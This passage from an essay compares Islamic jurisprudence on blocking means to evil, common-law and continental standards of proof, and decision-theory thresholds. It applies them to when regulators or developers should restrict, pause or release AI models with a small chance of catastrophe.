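The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995), a resolution by a body of jurists from across the Muslim world, bases its rulings on both how likely a means is to lead to evil and how its harm compares with its benefit. It permits a means that rarely leads to evil or whose benefits are more likely than its harm. It forbids a means that leads to evil definitely or in most cases, or whose likely harm is greater than its benefit.

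The two tests could conflict over a release with a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It would be permissible under one test because the harm is rare, and forbidden under the other because the expected harm is greater than the benefit. The Academy did not say which test should prevail. We could avoid the conflict by reading "likely to result" as excluding anything improbable, but that would ignore al-Burhani's point about danger.

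### Limits on precaution

Under a well-known maxim, averting harm takes priority over gaining benefit. Okenwa applies it when the harm equals or exceeds the benefit. On this reading, the maxim breaks ties in favor of avoiding harm but does not make every small harm a reason for a ban.

The maxim is less helpful when both choices cause harm. If a pause delays a cure, we can describe the deaths of patients in the meantime as either a lost benefit or a harm. The maxim favours the pause if they are a lost benefit, but if they are a harm, jurists would look for the lesser evil. Suppose a three-month pause would certainly lead to 5,000 deaths by delaying a treatment, while releasing the model would cause 950 expected deaths. Releasing it is then the lesser evil. The choice should not depend on whether we call the 5,000 deaths a harm or a lost benefit. In practice, the benefit would be far less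 certain than in this example.

*The Rule “What is Forbidden to Ban Excuses of the Bad Deeds”* (Obadeh and Al-Jamhoor, 2020) studies the rule that an act jurists forbid only because it may lead to harm becomes permissible when its benefit outweighs that harm. A standard example is that a man may look at a woman he is considering marrying, although such looking is generally forbidden to prevent adultery.

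*The Tenth Source* applies similar reasoning to more serious prohibitions. Muslims may ransom captives from rebels, although the money strengthens the rebels, and a community too weak to defend itself may pay a hostile state not to attack. The rule supports building exceptions into AI restrictions. Anthropic did something like this when it filtered biology questions for the public but lifted some of the filters for a small group.

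Jurists have also worried about overusing the doctrine. Shamsuddin cites a 2012 warning from the Egyptian Fatwa House, which issues non-binding legal opinions (fatwas), that overuse could make people give up things that are permissible, recommended or even obligatory. The worry is reasonable, because almost anything can lead to something forbidden. If the potential for harm were enough to justify a ban, few technologies would be allowed. In 2020 the mufti of Malaysia's Federal Territories used the doctrine to prohibit TikTok, citing the app's potential to weaken Islamic morals.

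Al-Ghazali, the eleventh-century theologian, considered the opposite problem: when a disaster is serious enough to justify an act that is normally a grave wrong. In *al-Mustasfa*, his book on legal theory, he describes an enemy army advancing behind a shield of Muslim captives. If the defenders shoot, they will kill innocent people, but if they don't, the army will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the captives.

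Al-Ghazali allowed the defenders to shoot, but only because the interest they were protecting was necessary, certain and universal. It had to be a basic good such as life, the threat to it had to be beyond doubt, and the whole community had to be at stake. If the enemy sheltered behind captives in a fortress, the Muslims could not shoot, because they had no need to take the fortress. The passengers of a sinking boat also could not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because they were not the whole community.

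Pausing a model is far less grave than killing captives, so it should not have to meet these conditions. A government that wanted to bomb a foreign data centre with its staff inside would have to meet them. It would fail the certainty condition unless it knew that the AI there was going to cause a catastrophe. The conditions are less useful for judging whether to release a model, because the defenders in al-Ghazali's example know that their arrows will kill the captives, while a developer imposes a small risk of death on a very large number of people.

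### Measuring the likelihood of harm

Shamsuddin proposes measuring the likelihood of harm with statistics. Jurists currently judge for themselves whether an act is likely to cause harm, and they can reach different answers on the same facts. Under the proposal, researchers would collect, check and analyse data on how often a lawful act leads to a forbidden one, and jurists would interpret the results under Islamic law.

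Shamsuddin illustrates this with a hypothetical social media platform that scholars fear will encourage illicit relationships. Researchers survey a representative sample of Muslim users and test whether particular features are correlated with forbidden behaviour. The scholars can then publish guidelines, recommend restrictions on the worst features or advise Muslims not to use the platform.

Such figures would be useful in the dispute over deferred sales, since neither Malik nor al-Shafi'i knew whether 10% or 45% of these sales concealed a loan at interest. But knowing that the figure was 30% would not have settled their disagreement, which was about how likely the harm must be before a jurist may forbid the sale.

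Shamsuddin says only that scholars should establish "clear thresholds" on that question, and gives none. The article cites al-Burhani on frequency and danger but does not explain how far a threshold should fall as the danger grows. It also does not specify whether to count harm by user, by use or by platform, although this choice can change whether the same product's harm is classed as rare or certain. A correlation between a feature and the behaviour would not show that the feature causes it, since people who already want illicit relationships may prefer platforms with that feature.

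The method is weakest for disasters that have never happened. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n.

After 1,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, about three times the invented risk for the developer's model. No developer will have 1,000 comparable releases, since each new model has different abilities. For this kind of risk, jurists, like everyone else, would have to rely on expert judgement and on estimates for each step towards the harm.

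### What Muslim scholars have written about AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the development and use of AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions. One is that AI must bring benefit and prevent harm. Another is that it must not involve threats to "individual, societal, or national security".

The default puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a ban, but the security condition could shift it to the developer. Read literally, the condition would rule out any model that threatens even one person, including a general-purpose model that can help a fraudster. The Academy presumably had a more serious threat in mind, but it did not say how serious or how likely the threat must be.

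Much of the scholars' discussion has been about whether a machine can issue a fatwa. In *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Fazal reviews responses from the Academy's 2025 session and from a conference that the Egyptian Fatwa House held that August. Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, would let muftis use AI to research a question but not to answer it for them. He also applied sadd al-dhara'i to AI in connection with digital harm and crime.

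The most detailed attempt to weigh AI's benefits and harms is *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek et al., 2026), from the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation. It uses a method called fiqh al-muwazanat, the jurisprudence of balancing. A scholar works out which basic goods a technology affects, how it works in practice and what it is likely to lead to, then decides which benefits and harms should take priority.

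They test the method on fatwas. AI could give religious guidance to Muslims who live far from any qualified scholar, and AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that many of these Muslims would otherwise have none. But they class easier access as an improvement to religious life and wrong guidance as a threat to religion itself. They conclude that AI must not issue fatwas independently, though scholars may use it for research.

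Their threshold for precaution is low. They would keep the ban even if AI could avoid major errors, because people might gradually stop consulting living scholars. They also apply the harm-first maxim more strictly than Okenwa does. If an AI system could improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content, they would prioritize preventing the exposure, without considering how likely it was or how much the children would learn. That standard would also make it hard to justify letting a child use a public library, where the child might also find harmful content.

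The paper's general rule is that where harm is "credible and far-reaching", restraint outweighs any speculative benefit. This sets a lower standard for claims of harm, which only have to be credible, than for claims of benefit, which have to be more than speculative. AbuTaleb and colleagues can justify this difference with the harm-first maxim, but that justification is weaker when the benefit is saving lives.

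Zafar's 2025 thesis, *From principles to practice*, uses the Hanafi distinction between certain and probable knowledge to suggest how medical AI should handle uncertainty and report its confidence. That could make a diagnosis safer to rely on, but it does not settle whether a regulator should allow the system.

Neither the Academy's resolution nor the Yaqeen paper discusses an AI catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control, or sets a probability at which someone should restrict AI. Fazal mentions that some thinkers have called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", but the rulings in the survey concern other matters. The closest these sources come to a threshold for restricting AI is "credible and far-reaching". An epidemic would plainly be far-reaching, but AbuTaleb and colleagues do not say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of one is credible.

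## Legal standards of proof and what judges take them to mean

Courts also act on claims that nobody can prove completely, and two judges who see the same evidence should reach the same result. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, therefore require stronger proof for some actions than for others. They describe each level of proof in words, and since the 1960s researchers have asked judges and jurors to translate those words into percentages.

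### What each standard permits

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of American judges, explains the main standards and what each allows. The lowest, reasonable suspicion, allows a police officer to stop a man briefly if the officer can point to specific facts, such as that the man was trying the doors of one parked car after another. To arrest him or search his home, the officer needs probable cause, which the US Supreme Court has described as a reasonable ground for believing that someone is guilty. The District of Columbia's highest court has held that, despite the name, the officer's belief need not be more likely to be true than false.

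In most civil cases, the claimant must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. Engel (2008), in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, quotes Pennsylvania's jury instructions. Jurors are to picture a balance with each side's evidence in its own pan, and to find for the claimant if it tips even slightly toward the claimant's side.

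American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some civil cases where more than money is at stake, such as fraud in many states, medical decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and ending a parent's rights over a child. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) describes how the Supreme Court imposed this standard on New York's family courts, which had been ending parental rights on a preponderance of the evidence. If a court wrongly leaves the parents their rights, the child stays in care but a later court can still allow an adoption, whereas parents whose rights are wrongly ended lose the child for good. The dissenting judges thought that New York had already balanced the two interests fairly, and they had a point, since a child cannot get back the years spent in care.

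A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard. Under the preponderance standard, the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. The Supreme Court has said that in a criminal trial, society takes almost all of that risk on itself.

Brief, reversible intrusions need the least proof. An officer who stops the wrong man can let him go within minutes, while a wrongly convicted man may lose years. But small intrusions add up if they repeatedly affect the same people. A man whom the police stop every week has a serious complaint even if each stop is short, and so does a biologist whose questions an AI filter blocks every day.

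Courts sometimes have to act before they have settled the facts. If a publisher is about to release a book that an author says is a copy, the author can ask for an interim injunction, an order to stop until the trial. In the District of Columbia, the author must show a "substantial probability" of winning, which courts there treat as a higher standard than probable cause. American courts generally also ask whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. They usually make the author put up money to compensate the publisher if the order proves to be a mistake.

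An injunction is the closest legal equivalent to pausing an AI model while testing continues. Courts can order compensation for a wrongly granted injunction, but this would be hard to do for a pause, because nobody could repay a patient who died waiting for a drug it delayed.

A regulator could also use the other standards of proof. It might demand a model's test records if it had reasonable suspicion that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it found a substantial probability, it might order a pause until better tests are ready. It could keep the criminal standard for prosecuting an executive who hid the results. Each of these claims is about what the model can do or what the executive did. If the claim were that releasing the model will cause a catastrophe, the invented probability of just under one in a thousand would not meet even reasonable suspicion, the standard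 for a police stop.

### One standard in continental Europe

In principle, French and German courts require the same standard of proof in a contract dispute as in a murder trial, which is the judge's personal conviction (in French, *intime conviction*). The French code of criminal procedure requires judges to search their conscience and answer one question: "Are you personally convinced?" In the case of a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last tsar, Germany's highest civil court held that even a very high probability is not enough and that a judge who starts with doubts must have overcome them.

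This approach began as a reaction against rules that gave each type of evidence a fixed value. Saifuddin recounts that European courts used such rules from the late thirteenth century to the late eighteenth. Two independent witnesses who agreed counted as full proof, but a single witness never did, however believable. Enlightenment thinkers and French revolutionaries replaced those rules with the judge's own evaluation of the evidence.

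Lawyers disagree about how much personal conviction differs from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) report that comparative scholars seem to accept the two as equivalent, and that the French justice ministry translates its standard as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Italian jurist Michele Taruffo, whom Engel cites, denied that the two standards are the same.

The difference from American practice is clearest in civil cases, where a claimant whose case is 60% likely to be true should win in Pennsylvania and lose in France. Continental lawmakers and courts can soften the effect of their higher standard by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, accepting evidence that events followed their usual pattern, or relaxing the standard for proving the amount of damage.

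Personal conviction is a problematic standard for decisions about AI because outsiders cannot check it, and an overconfident official may feel convinced by very little evidence. Engel suggests that asking judges for their own conviction has the advantage of making them feel personally accountable. Requiring a named executive to be convinced that a model is safe might have the same effect, but a regulator would still need to see the evidence.

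### What judges say the words mean

Three surveys asked judges to express standards of proof as percentages. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, used replies from about a third of the 1,200 state and federal judges who were mailed a questionnaire. McCauliff wrote to every federal judge in 1981 and got 195 completed questionnaires. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* surveyed 124 judges, all but three from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

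The table gives the average answers, with the 1971 scale of 0 to 10 converted to percentages. The last column shows the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lay from the average.

| Standard | 1971 | 1982 | 2016 | Standard deviation in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | – | 29.6% | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | – | 44.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
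| Preponderance | 61% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Substantial probability | – | – | 55.3% | 17.6 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | – | 75.0% | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 89% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

The average probability of guilt that judges require for proof beyond a reasonable doubt has stayed near 90% for four decades, but individual judges differ. In the 1971 survey, 31% of the judges would have convicted at 8 out of 10 or less, and about as many required 10 out of 10. The federal judge Jack Weinstein pointed out that a judge who really required 100% could never convict anyone.

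The figure for preponderance partly reflects the survey's answer format. Judges in the 2016 survey had to answer in steps of five percentage points, so a judge who meant "just over half" had to choose between 50% and 55%.

Judges agreed least about the standards they apply before trial. For reasonable suspicion, answers of 20% and 60% were both within one standard deviation of the average, so one judge could uphold a police stop that another would rule unlawful on the same facts. Judges put probable cause almost level with preponderance, although the law sets it lower. In the 1982 answers, 78 of 166 judges put probable cause below 50%, 52 put it at 50%, and 36 put it higher, so they were not all making the same mistake.

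AI regulators could expect the same problem. They would probably use early, limited measures most often, such as demanding records or delaying a release, and a phrase like "reasonable suspicion" gives officials the least guidance for those measures.

None of these surveys used a random sample in which every judge replied. The 2016 article describes its group as a convenience sample, meaning judges who were easy to reach. The surveys also recorded what judges said about a phrase, which may differ from what they do when trying a defendant. One judge told McCauliff that without a case to decide, any statement about the standards is purely "subjective".

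Even so, a court has used such figures in overturning a verdict. After a street robbery in Washington, the victim identified a juvenile and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The trial judge found him guilty on her testimony alone. In 2004 the appeal court reversed the finding by two votes to one, partly because it thought very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

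The court relied on the 1971 survey, in which nearly a third of judges accepted 80% or less. It also treated the victim's confidence as the probability of guilt, but a witness's confidence can be higher or lower than the chance that the witness is right.

### What jurors do with the words

Jurors distinguish much less between the standards than judges do. Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students, who then deliberated and answered the same questions as the judges. On average, the jurors put reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of 10 and preponderance at 7.7. A claimant before jurors like these would need a far stronger case than the law requires. In a civil case against a New York cab company, the jury came back to ask whether it should apply the "beyond the shadow of a doubt" standard.

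The jurors also wanted more certainty for graver crimes, averaging 8.6 for murder and 7.4 for petty theft, although the law sets one standard for both. Their view is closer to the Islamic rule that the required grade depends on the punishment.

Numbers seem to convey standards of proof better than verbal definitions do. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes mock-trial experiments in which Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) gave some students legal definitions of the standards and others a threshold of 51%, 71% or 91%. Changing the legal definition had no effect on verdicts, but higher percentages led to more acquittals. A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, found that definitions combining words and numbers also worked. It suggests that a percentage is clearer because people can see where it lies between 0 and 100.

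The wording of jury instructions can still affect how jurors decide. In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, those told that a reasonable doubt is essentially any doubt were the least likely to convict. In a 1996 study of 480 adults in six-person juries, different instructions also changed the deliberations. Those jurors put the prosecution's burden of proof at only 61% on average, and some convicted on weak evidence.

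The measured threshold also depends on how researchers ask. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson tested two American definitions of proof beyond reasonable doubt on employees of a British pharmaceutical company. One refers to proof that a reasonable person would be willing to act on in the most important affairs of life, and the other to doubt that would make such a person hesitate.

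Participants completed two tasks, in either order. In direct rating, they gave a single percentage for the phrase. In the membership-function method, they rated how well each of 21 percentages fitted the phrase, and the researchers took the best fit. The "willing to act" definition averaged 89.1% by direct rating and 94.6% by best fit. The "hesitate" definition averaged 39.9% and 79.1%.

The "hesitate" group was asked directly how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. An answer of "40%" may therefore mean 40% doubt, which leaves a 60% belief in guilt, so it doesn't show that people would convict at 40%. Dhami and colleagues add that people give the lowest acceptable figure in direct rating, while the other method finds the figure that fits best.

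A survey of officials about AI could go wrong in the same way if it treated "How sure of danger must you be to pause a model?" and "How sure of safety must you be to release it?" as asking for the same threshold. Suppose an official answers 60% to the first and 95% to the second. A model that is 20% likely to be dangerous meets neither threshold, so the official's answers don't determine whether to pause or release it.

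Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and those in the pharmaceutical company had no case to consider. But the answers are somewhat related to verdicts. In *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, 113 members of the British public judged a hypothetical burglary, and both measures helped predict who would convict. The membership-function method predicted verdicts better than direct rating did.

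English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt. In *Reasonable doubt?*, Zander (2026) reviews two studies of what people take "sure" to mean and calls for an expert committee to consider whether jurors need more help.

### The dispute over putting a number on proof

Most judges still refuse to give jurors a numerical threshold for proof. More than 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed having jurors estimate a probability and letting the court convert it into a verdict. Some who wrote to McCauliff called percentages mechanical and unrealistic.

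The legal scholar Laurence Tribe made the best-known case against numerical standards of proof in 1971. He feared that precise figures would overwhelm evidence that nobody can measure, such as a witness's manner. He also argued that if a court tells jurors what risk of convicting an innocent person is acceptable, they will settle for less certainty than they otherwise would. In a 1988 case, Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical probabilities help in investment, gambling and research but are unlikely to help a jury. The dissenting judge in the Washington robbery case called the effort to quantify proof "a search for fool's gold".

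A little evidence goes against Tribe's second fear. Simon and Mahan asked half their jurors for a probability before a verdict, and 38% of those jurors favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 51% of the others. Putting a number on guilt seemed to make people more careful. The two groups had only 32 and 37 members, so the gap could easily be due to chance, although the students showed the same pattern.

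The main argument for defining standards of proof numerically is that defendants would be treated more equally. Harry Saunders trained 130 business professionals in probability and then surveyed them. Their figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt ranged from 50% to 99.9%, so a verdict could depend on which of them sat on the jury. Weinstein conceded that any chosen percentage is somewhat arbitrary but thought the gain in uniformity could justify it.

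In *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously*, Newman (2019), a federal appeals judge, proposes telling jurors that proof requires a certainty of "at least 95" on a scale from 0 to 100, but would not call this a probability. One of Newman's reasons is that probability concerns future events, whereas the defendant either committed the crime or did not. That objection is weak, because we can sensibly say that a coin already tossed and covered by a hand is 50% likely to be heads.

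*Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* discusses the views of the philosopher Larry Laudan, who raised a harder problem for any numerical threshold. He complained that the reasonable-doubt formula is not a real standard of proof because it depends on a juror's confidence instead of the strength of the evidence. Newman's 95% figure would not solve this, because a careless juror can feel 95% certain on poor evidence. Similarly, an AI developer who reports 95% confidence in a model's safety should also have to show which tests support that figure.

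Tribe's worries about juries apply less to regulators, who can take weeks, ask a statistician for help and publish their reasons. But regulators also have to write for readers who may misunderstand them.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Respondents in a survey of 556 people took the phrase to mean 65 to 75%, and the researchers advised using words and numbers together. Anthropic has described the catastrophic risk from one of its models as "low, but still not negligible", which leaves even more room for misunderstanding.

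A figure can still be worse than none if no evidence supports it. After the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for turning engineers' judgements into risk figures without using the historical data, and the resulting figures were far too low.

### When a high probability is not proof

Some lawyers deny that a high probability is ever enough proof on its own. In 1850 the highest court in Massachusetts said that even a strong probability "arising from the doctrine of chances" does not prove a criminal charge. The German court that ruled on the Anastasia case took a similar view.

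In a well-known example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no evidence except the count. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organiser should win if preponderance of the evidence simply means a probability above 50%. The organiser could then sue every other spectator and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

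Raising the percentage does not remove the difficulty. If only ten of the thousand had paid, each spectator would be 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, above Newman's 95%. Most people would still hesitate to convict one of them of fraud on that basis.

One explanation is that the count would have been practically the same if this spectator had bought a ticket, whereas a witness who says she saw him climb the fence would probably not have said so if he had paid. Another is that the organiser could have kept ticket stubs or called a gatekeeper to testify, and a court may reasonably ask why it has neither kind of evidence.

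People still struggle to apply the standard of proof even when they know the threshold. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil trial in which statistical evidence put the likelihood of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. The study tested whether stating the standard as 51% would help, and concluded that such evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

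The strongest reply is that all evidence is fallible. If an eyewitness is right 80% of the time and a statistic is right 99% of the time, a court that trusts only the eyewitness will convict more innocent people, so someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should prefer the statistic. The objection therefore depends on the idea that a court that convicts someone also blames that person for a particular act, and that the person can fairly demand evidence about the act.

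Managing a hazard usually involves no such blame. Suppose tests show that 3% of a batch of engine parts will crack in flight. An airline that grounds every aircraft with those parts will ground many sound ones, but it has not accused anyone. A government may likewise restrict a new AI model because similar models have often proved dangerous, even if it has no evidence yet about this one.

The fact in dispute can itself be a probability. For example, a regulator could require clear and convincing evidence that the chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in ten thousand, and statistics would be a natural way to provide it.

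The objection applies again when the authorities single someone out. Fining a developer for causing an epidemic would require evidence that its own model caused it, not just a figure for how often such models cause harm. A company that bans a user because people in the same country or profession often misuse its model treats that user like the spectator at the rodeo. A filter that blocks a dangerous question from everyone is easier to defend, because the block depends on what the person asked.

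Bare statistics can also be poor evidence about a hazard, for a reason unrelated to blame. AI models differ from one another much more than engine parts from the same batch do, so a safety record from older models can give a precise percentage that is a poor guide to a new model's safety. The remedy is to test the new model, just as the organiser should have kept the ticket stubs.

### The Islamic grades and the legal standards compared

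Saifuddin matches both proof beyond reasonable doubt and clear and convincing evidence to ghalabat al-zann (preponderant belief), and the preponderance standard to ordinary zann. Despite the similar wording, preponderant belief is much stronger than a preponderance of the evidence. The German requirement that a judge overcome any doubt is close to Ibn Abidin's test for ghalabat al-zann, which is whether a person can set the other possibility aside.

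The match with reasonable doubt is less secure. Classical jurists required yaqin (certainty) for the gravest punishments and let doubt avert them, as reasonable doubt does in a common-law court. Rosendahl's *A World of Doubt* treats both as standards based on doubt and compares them with East Asian ones. The difference may be small in practice, because a court that convicts on witness testimony can never rule out a lie.

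The scales differ most at the bottom. A claim that is probably false counts for nothing in an Islamic trial, but many American judges would let the police stop someone on a suspicion of 30 or 40%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Islamic grades in the table govern verdicts, and a police stop comes long before a verdict. Muslim jurists used a separate doctrine, blocking the means, to prevent harms that were less likely than not.

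| Islamic grade | Closest legal standard | Where they match | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaqin (certainty) | Beyond reasonable doubt | Real doubt saves the accused from the gravest punishments | Yaqin in theory excludes error, while judges average about 90%; Islamic courts also required set numbers of witnesses |
| Ghalabat al-zann (preponderant belief) | Clear and convincing evidence; continental personal conviction | The judge can set the other possibility aside | Islamic courts require it for ordinary property claims, American courts only for graver civil cases |
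| Zann (leaning belief) | Preponderance of the evidence | One side is more likely to be right | A bare 51% wins a common-law civil case, but weak zann does not support an Islamic judgment |
| Shakk (even doubt) | Evenly balanced evidence | The claimant loses | Islamic jurists presume that the last certain state continues, while common-law courts look to who has the burden of proof |
| Wahm (the less likely possibility) | None at trial; reasonable suspicion and probable cause can fall this low | Neither system gives a verdict on it | Common-law police may stop, and sometimes arrest, a person on it |

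## Calculating a threshold from the costs of error

Jurists and courts settled most of their standards of proof by custom and argument. In the late 1960s, the American legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison independently showed how to calculate a standard from the harm each kind of mistake causes. They took the method from decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions when the outcome is uncertain.

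### The rule for two errors

Suppose a regulator must either restrict a model or leave it alone. Let p be the regulator's credence that the feared harm is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of a missed harm.

If the regulator restricts the model, it makes a mistake only when the harm is not real. The probability of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it leaves the model alone, it makes a mistake only when the harm is real, and the expected cost is p × L. Restricting is the better choice when

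p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C. Dividing by C + L gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L).

Koppl (2018) states the courtroom version in words: convict only if the expected costs of acquittal exceed its expected benefits.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. If convicting an innocent person, the false alarm in a criminal court, is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, close to the average that judges give in surveys. If the missed harm is ten times as bad as the false alarm, the same formula gives 1/11, or 9%.

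Pi and colleagues cite other ratios from the English judges Matthew Hale, who preferred five to one (a threshold of 83%), and John Fortescue, who preferred twenty to one (95%). Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, adds the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who would have acquitted a thousand guilty people to save one innocent (99.9%), and Otto von Bismarck, who reportedly reversed Blackstone's ratio (9%). Judges have often quoted such ratios with approval but have refused defence lawyers' requests to read one to the jury.

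The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying the stakes on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance between them. So if a new model could cure ten times as many patients as the last one and also kill ten times as many people, the threshold for restricting it stays the same.

The formula is useless if one kind of error is treated as infinitely bad. Pi and colleagues summarize an account, disputed by some historians, in which early English jurors feared that convicting an innocent person would damn their souls. That fear put the threshold for conviction at 100%, so on this account the jurors acquitted if they had any doubt. Someone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad gets a threshold of zero and would have to restrict anything with the slightest chance of causing it.

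### What a correct decision is worth

The formula counts only mistakes. In 1971 Laurence Tribe, the critic of numerical proof, argued that it should also include the value of correct decisions. A trial has four possible outcomes, and the full formula uses all of them:

threshold = (true acquittal − false conviction) / [(true acquittal − false conviction) + (true conviction − false acquittal)].

The legal scholar Erik Lillquist suggested values of 0 for a true acquittal, 1 for a true conviction, −1 for a false acquittal and −10 for a false conviction. The threshold is then

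(0 + 10) / [(0 + 10) + (1 + 1)] = 10/12, or 83%.

A false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but the threshold has dropped by eight points because convicting a guilty person now counts as a gain.

In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (2009), Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders compared several proposals that all kept Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio but valued correct verdicts differently. The resulting thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%. Laudan and Saunders concluded that there is no theoretical basis for expecting every plausible set of values to give a very high standard.

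They also argue that Blackstone's ratio makes no sense when applied to values. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's figures changes the value of a false acquittal to −11 and a false conviction to −20. The ratio falls below two to one, but the threshold stays at 83% because the differences between outcomes are the same. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero point of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

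The short formula, C / (C + L), still works if C is how much better it is to leave a model alone than to restrict it when the harm is not real, and L is how much better it is to restrict the model when the harm is real. Lillquist's figures then give C = 10 and L = 2, so the threshold is again 83%. The common mistake is to set L equal to the whole disaster. If a restriction would prevent only half of an epidemic, L includes only that half.

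In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) defends leaving correct verdicts out of the calculation. On this view, a judge should care only about giving people the punishment they deserve. Correct acquittals and correct convictions both do that perfectly, so neither has a cost. The cost of a false conviction grows with the punishment. If every three years in prison counts as one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as costly as a false acquittal, which gives a threshold of 91%. Theft, which carries at most four years and a fine under Dutch law, gives a threshold of 57%. Günther offers these figures only as a demonstration.

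This defence does not apply to AI, because it deliberately ignores the crimes that a conviction prevents, and the purpose of restricting a model is to prevent harm. It also keeps the threshold above 50% by design. Walen, by contrast, objects that adding up consequences can justify punishing people who are probably innocent, and concludes that only desert can be the basis for a standard for punishment. Delaying a model does not punish anyone, so a threshold below 50% is much less troubling for a regulator.

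### Why the threshold does not fix the number of mistakes

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee the ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction that many readers of Blackstone have taken as a target for the courts.

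Two courts can follow the same rule correctly and still produce very different ratios of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. Suppose both convict above 91% and judge probabilities accurately. In the first town, prosecutors bring mostly strong cases, and the court tries 1,000 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 20 who are each 50% likely. It frees 10 guilty people and convicts 50 innocent ones, a ratio of one to five. In the second town, prosecutors bring mostly weak cases, and the court tries 100 people at 95% and 1,000 at 50%. It frees 500 guilty people and convicts 5 innocent ones, a ratio of a hundred to one.

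Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, considers DeKay's argument unrefuted and instead proposes judging a justice system by how many verdicts it gets right and wrong. Nobody could check decisions about AI catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes would have to happen many times first.

DeKay's point matters for how the public judges a regulator. Suppose a regulator has a threshold of 9% and pauses 100 models, each with a 10% chance of serious harm. It should expect about 90 of those pauses to be false alarms. Critics could truthfully report that rate, but it would not be evidence that the threshold was too low.

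The people applying a threshold may also misjudge the probabilities. Vars (2010) argues in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* that the best standard depends on the strength of the evidence, the accuracy of the adjudicators and the mix of cases, as well as the values of the outcomes. If officials say "10%" about dangers that prove real only 5% of the time, a 9% threshold works like a 4.5% threshold. They should correct their estimates or, if they can't, double the threshold.

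### Punishing past acts and licensing future ones

Kaplow asks which threshold would do most for the welfare of everyone affected, including people who never come to court. A lower threshold makes punishment more likely, so it deters more harmful acts. But it also discourages harmless or useful ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, doctors who fear lawsuits avoid high-risk patients.

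The best threshold depends partly on how many people are close to changing their minds. Making it easier to prove that a factory illegally dumped waste will deter few factories if most already obey the rule, but it will deter many if many are undecided about whether to obey.

For licences and other permissions the calculation is simpler, because the authority decides directly whether the act takes place. Refusing a harmful act prevents its harm but loses whatever benefit it would have brought, and refusing a harmless act only loses the benefit. If the benefit B is the same in both cases and a harmful act does damage H, the authority should refuse when p × H exceeds B, which makes the threshold

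B / H.

The threshold is therefore very low when the possible harm is enormous compared with the benefit. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing that person to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence. Doctors already reason this way. They may recommend a cheap vitamin on a small chance that it helps, but want near-certainty before giving a dangerous cancer treatment.

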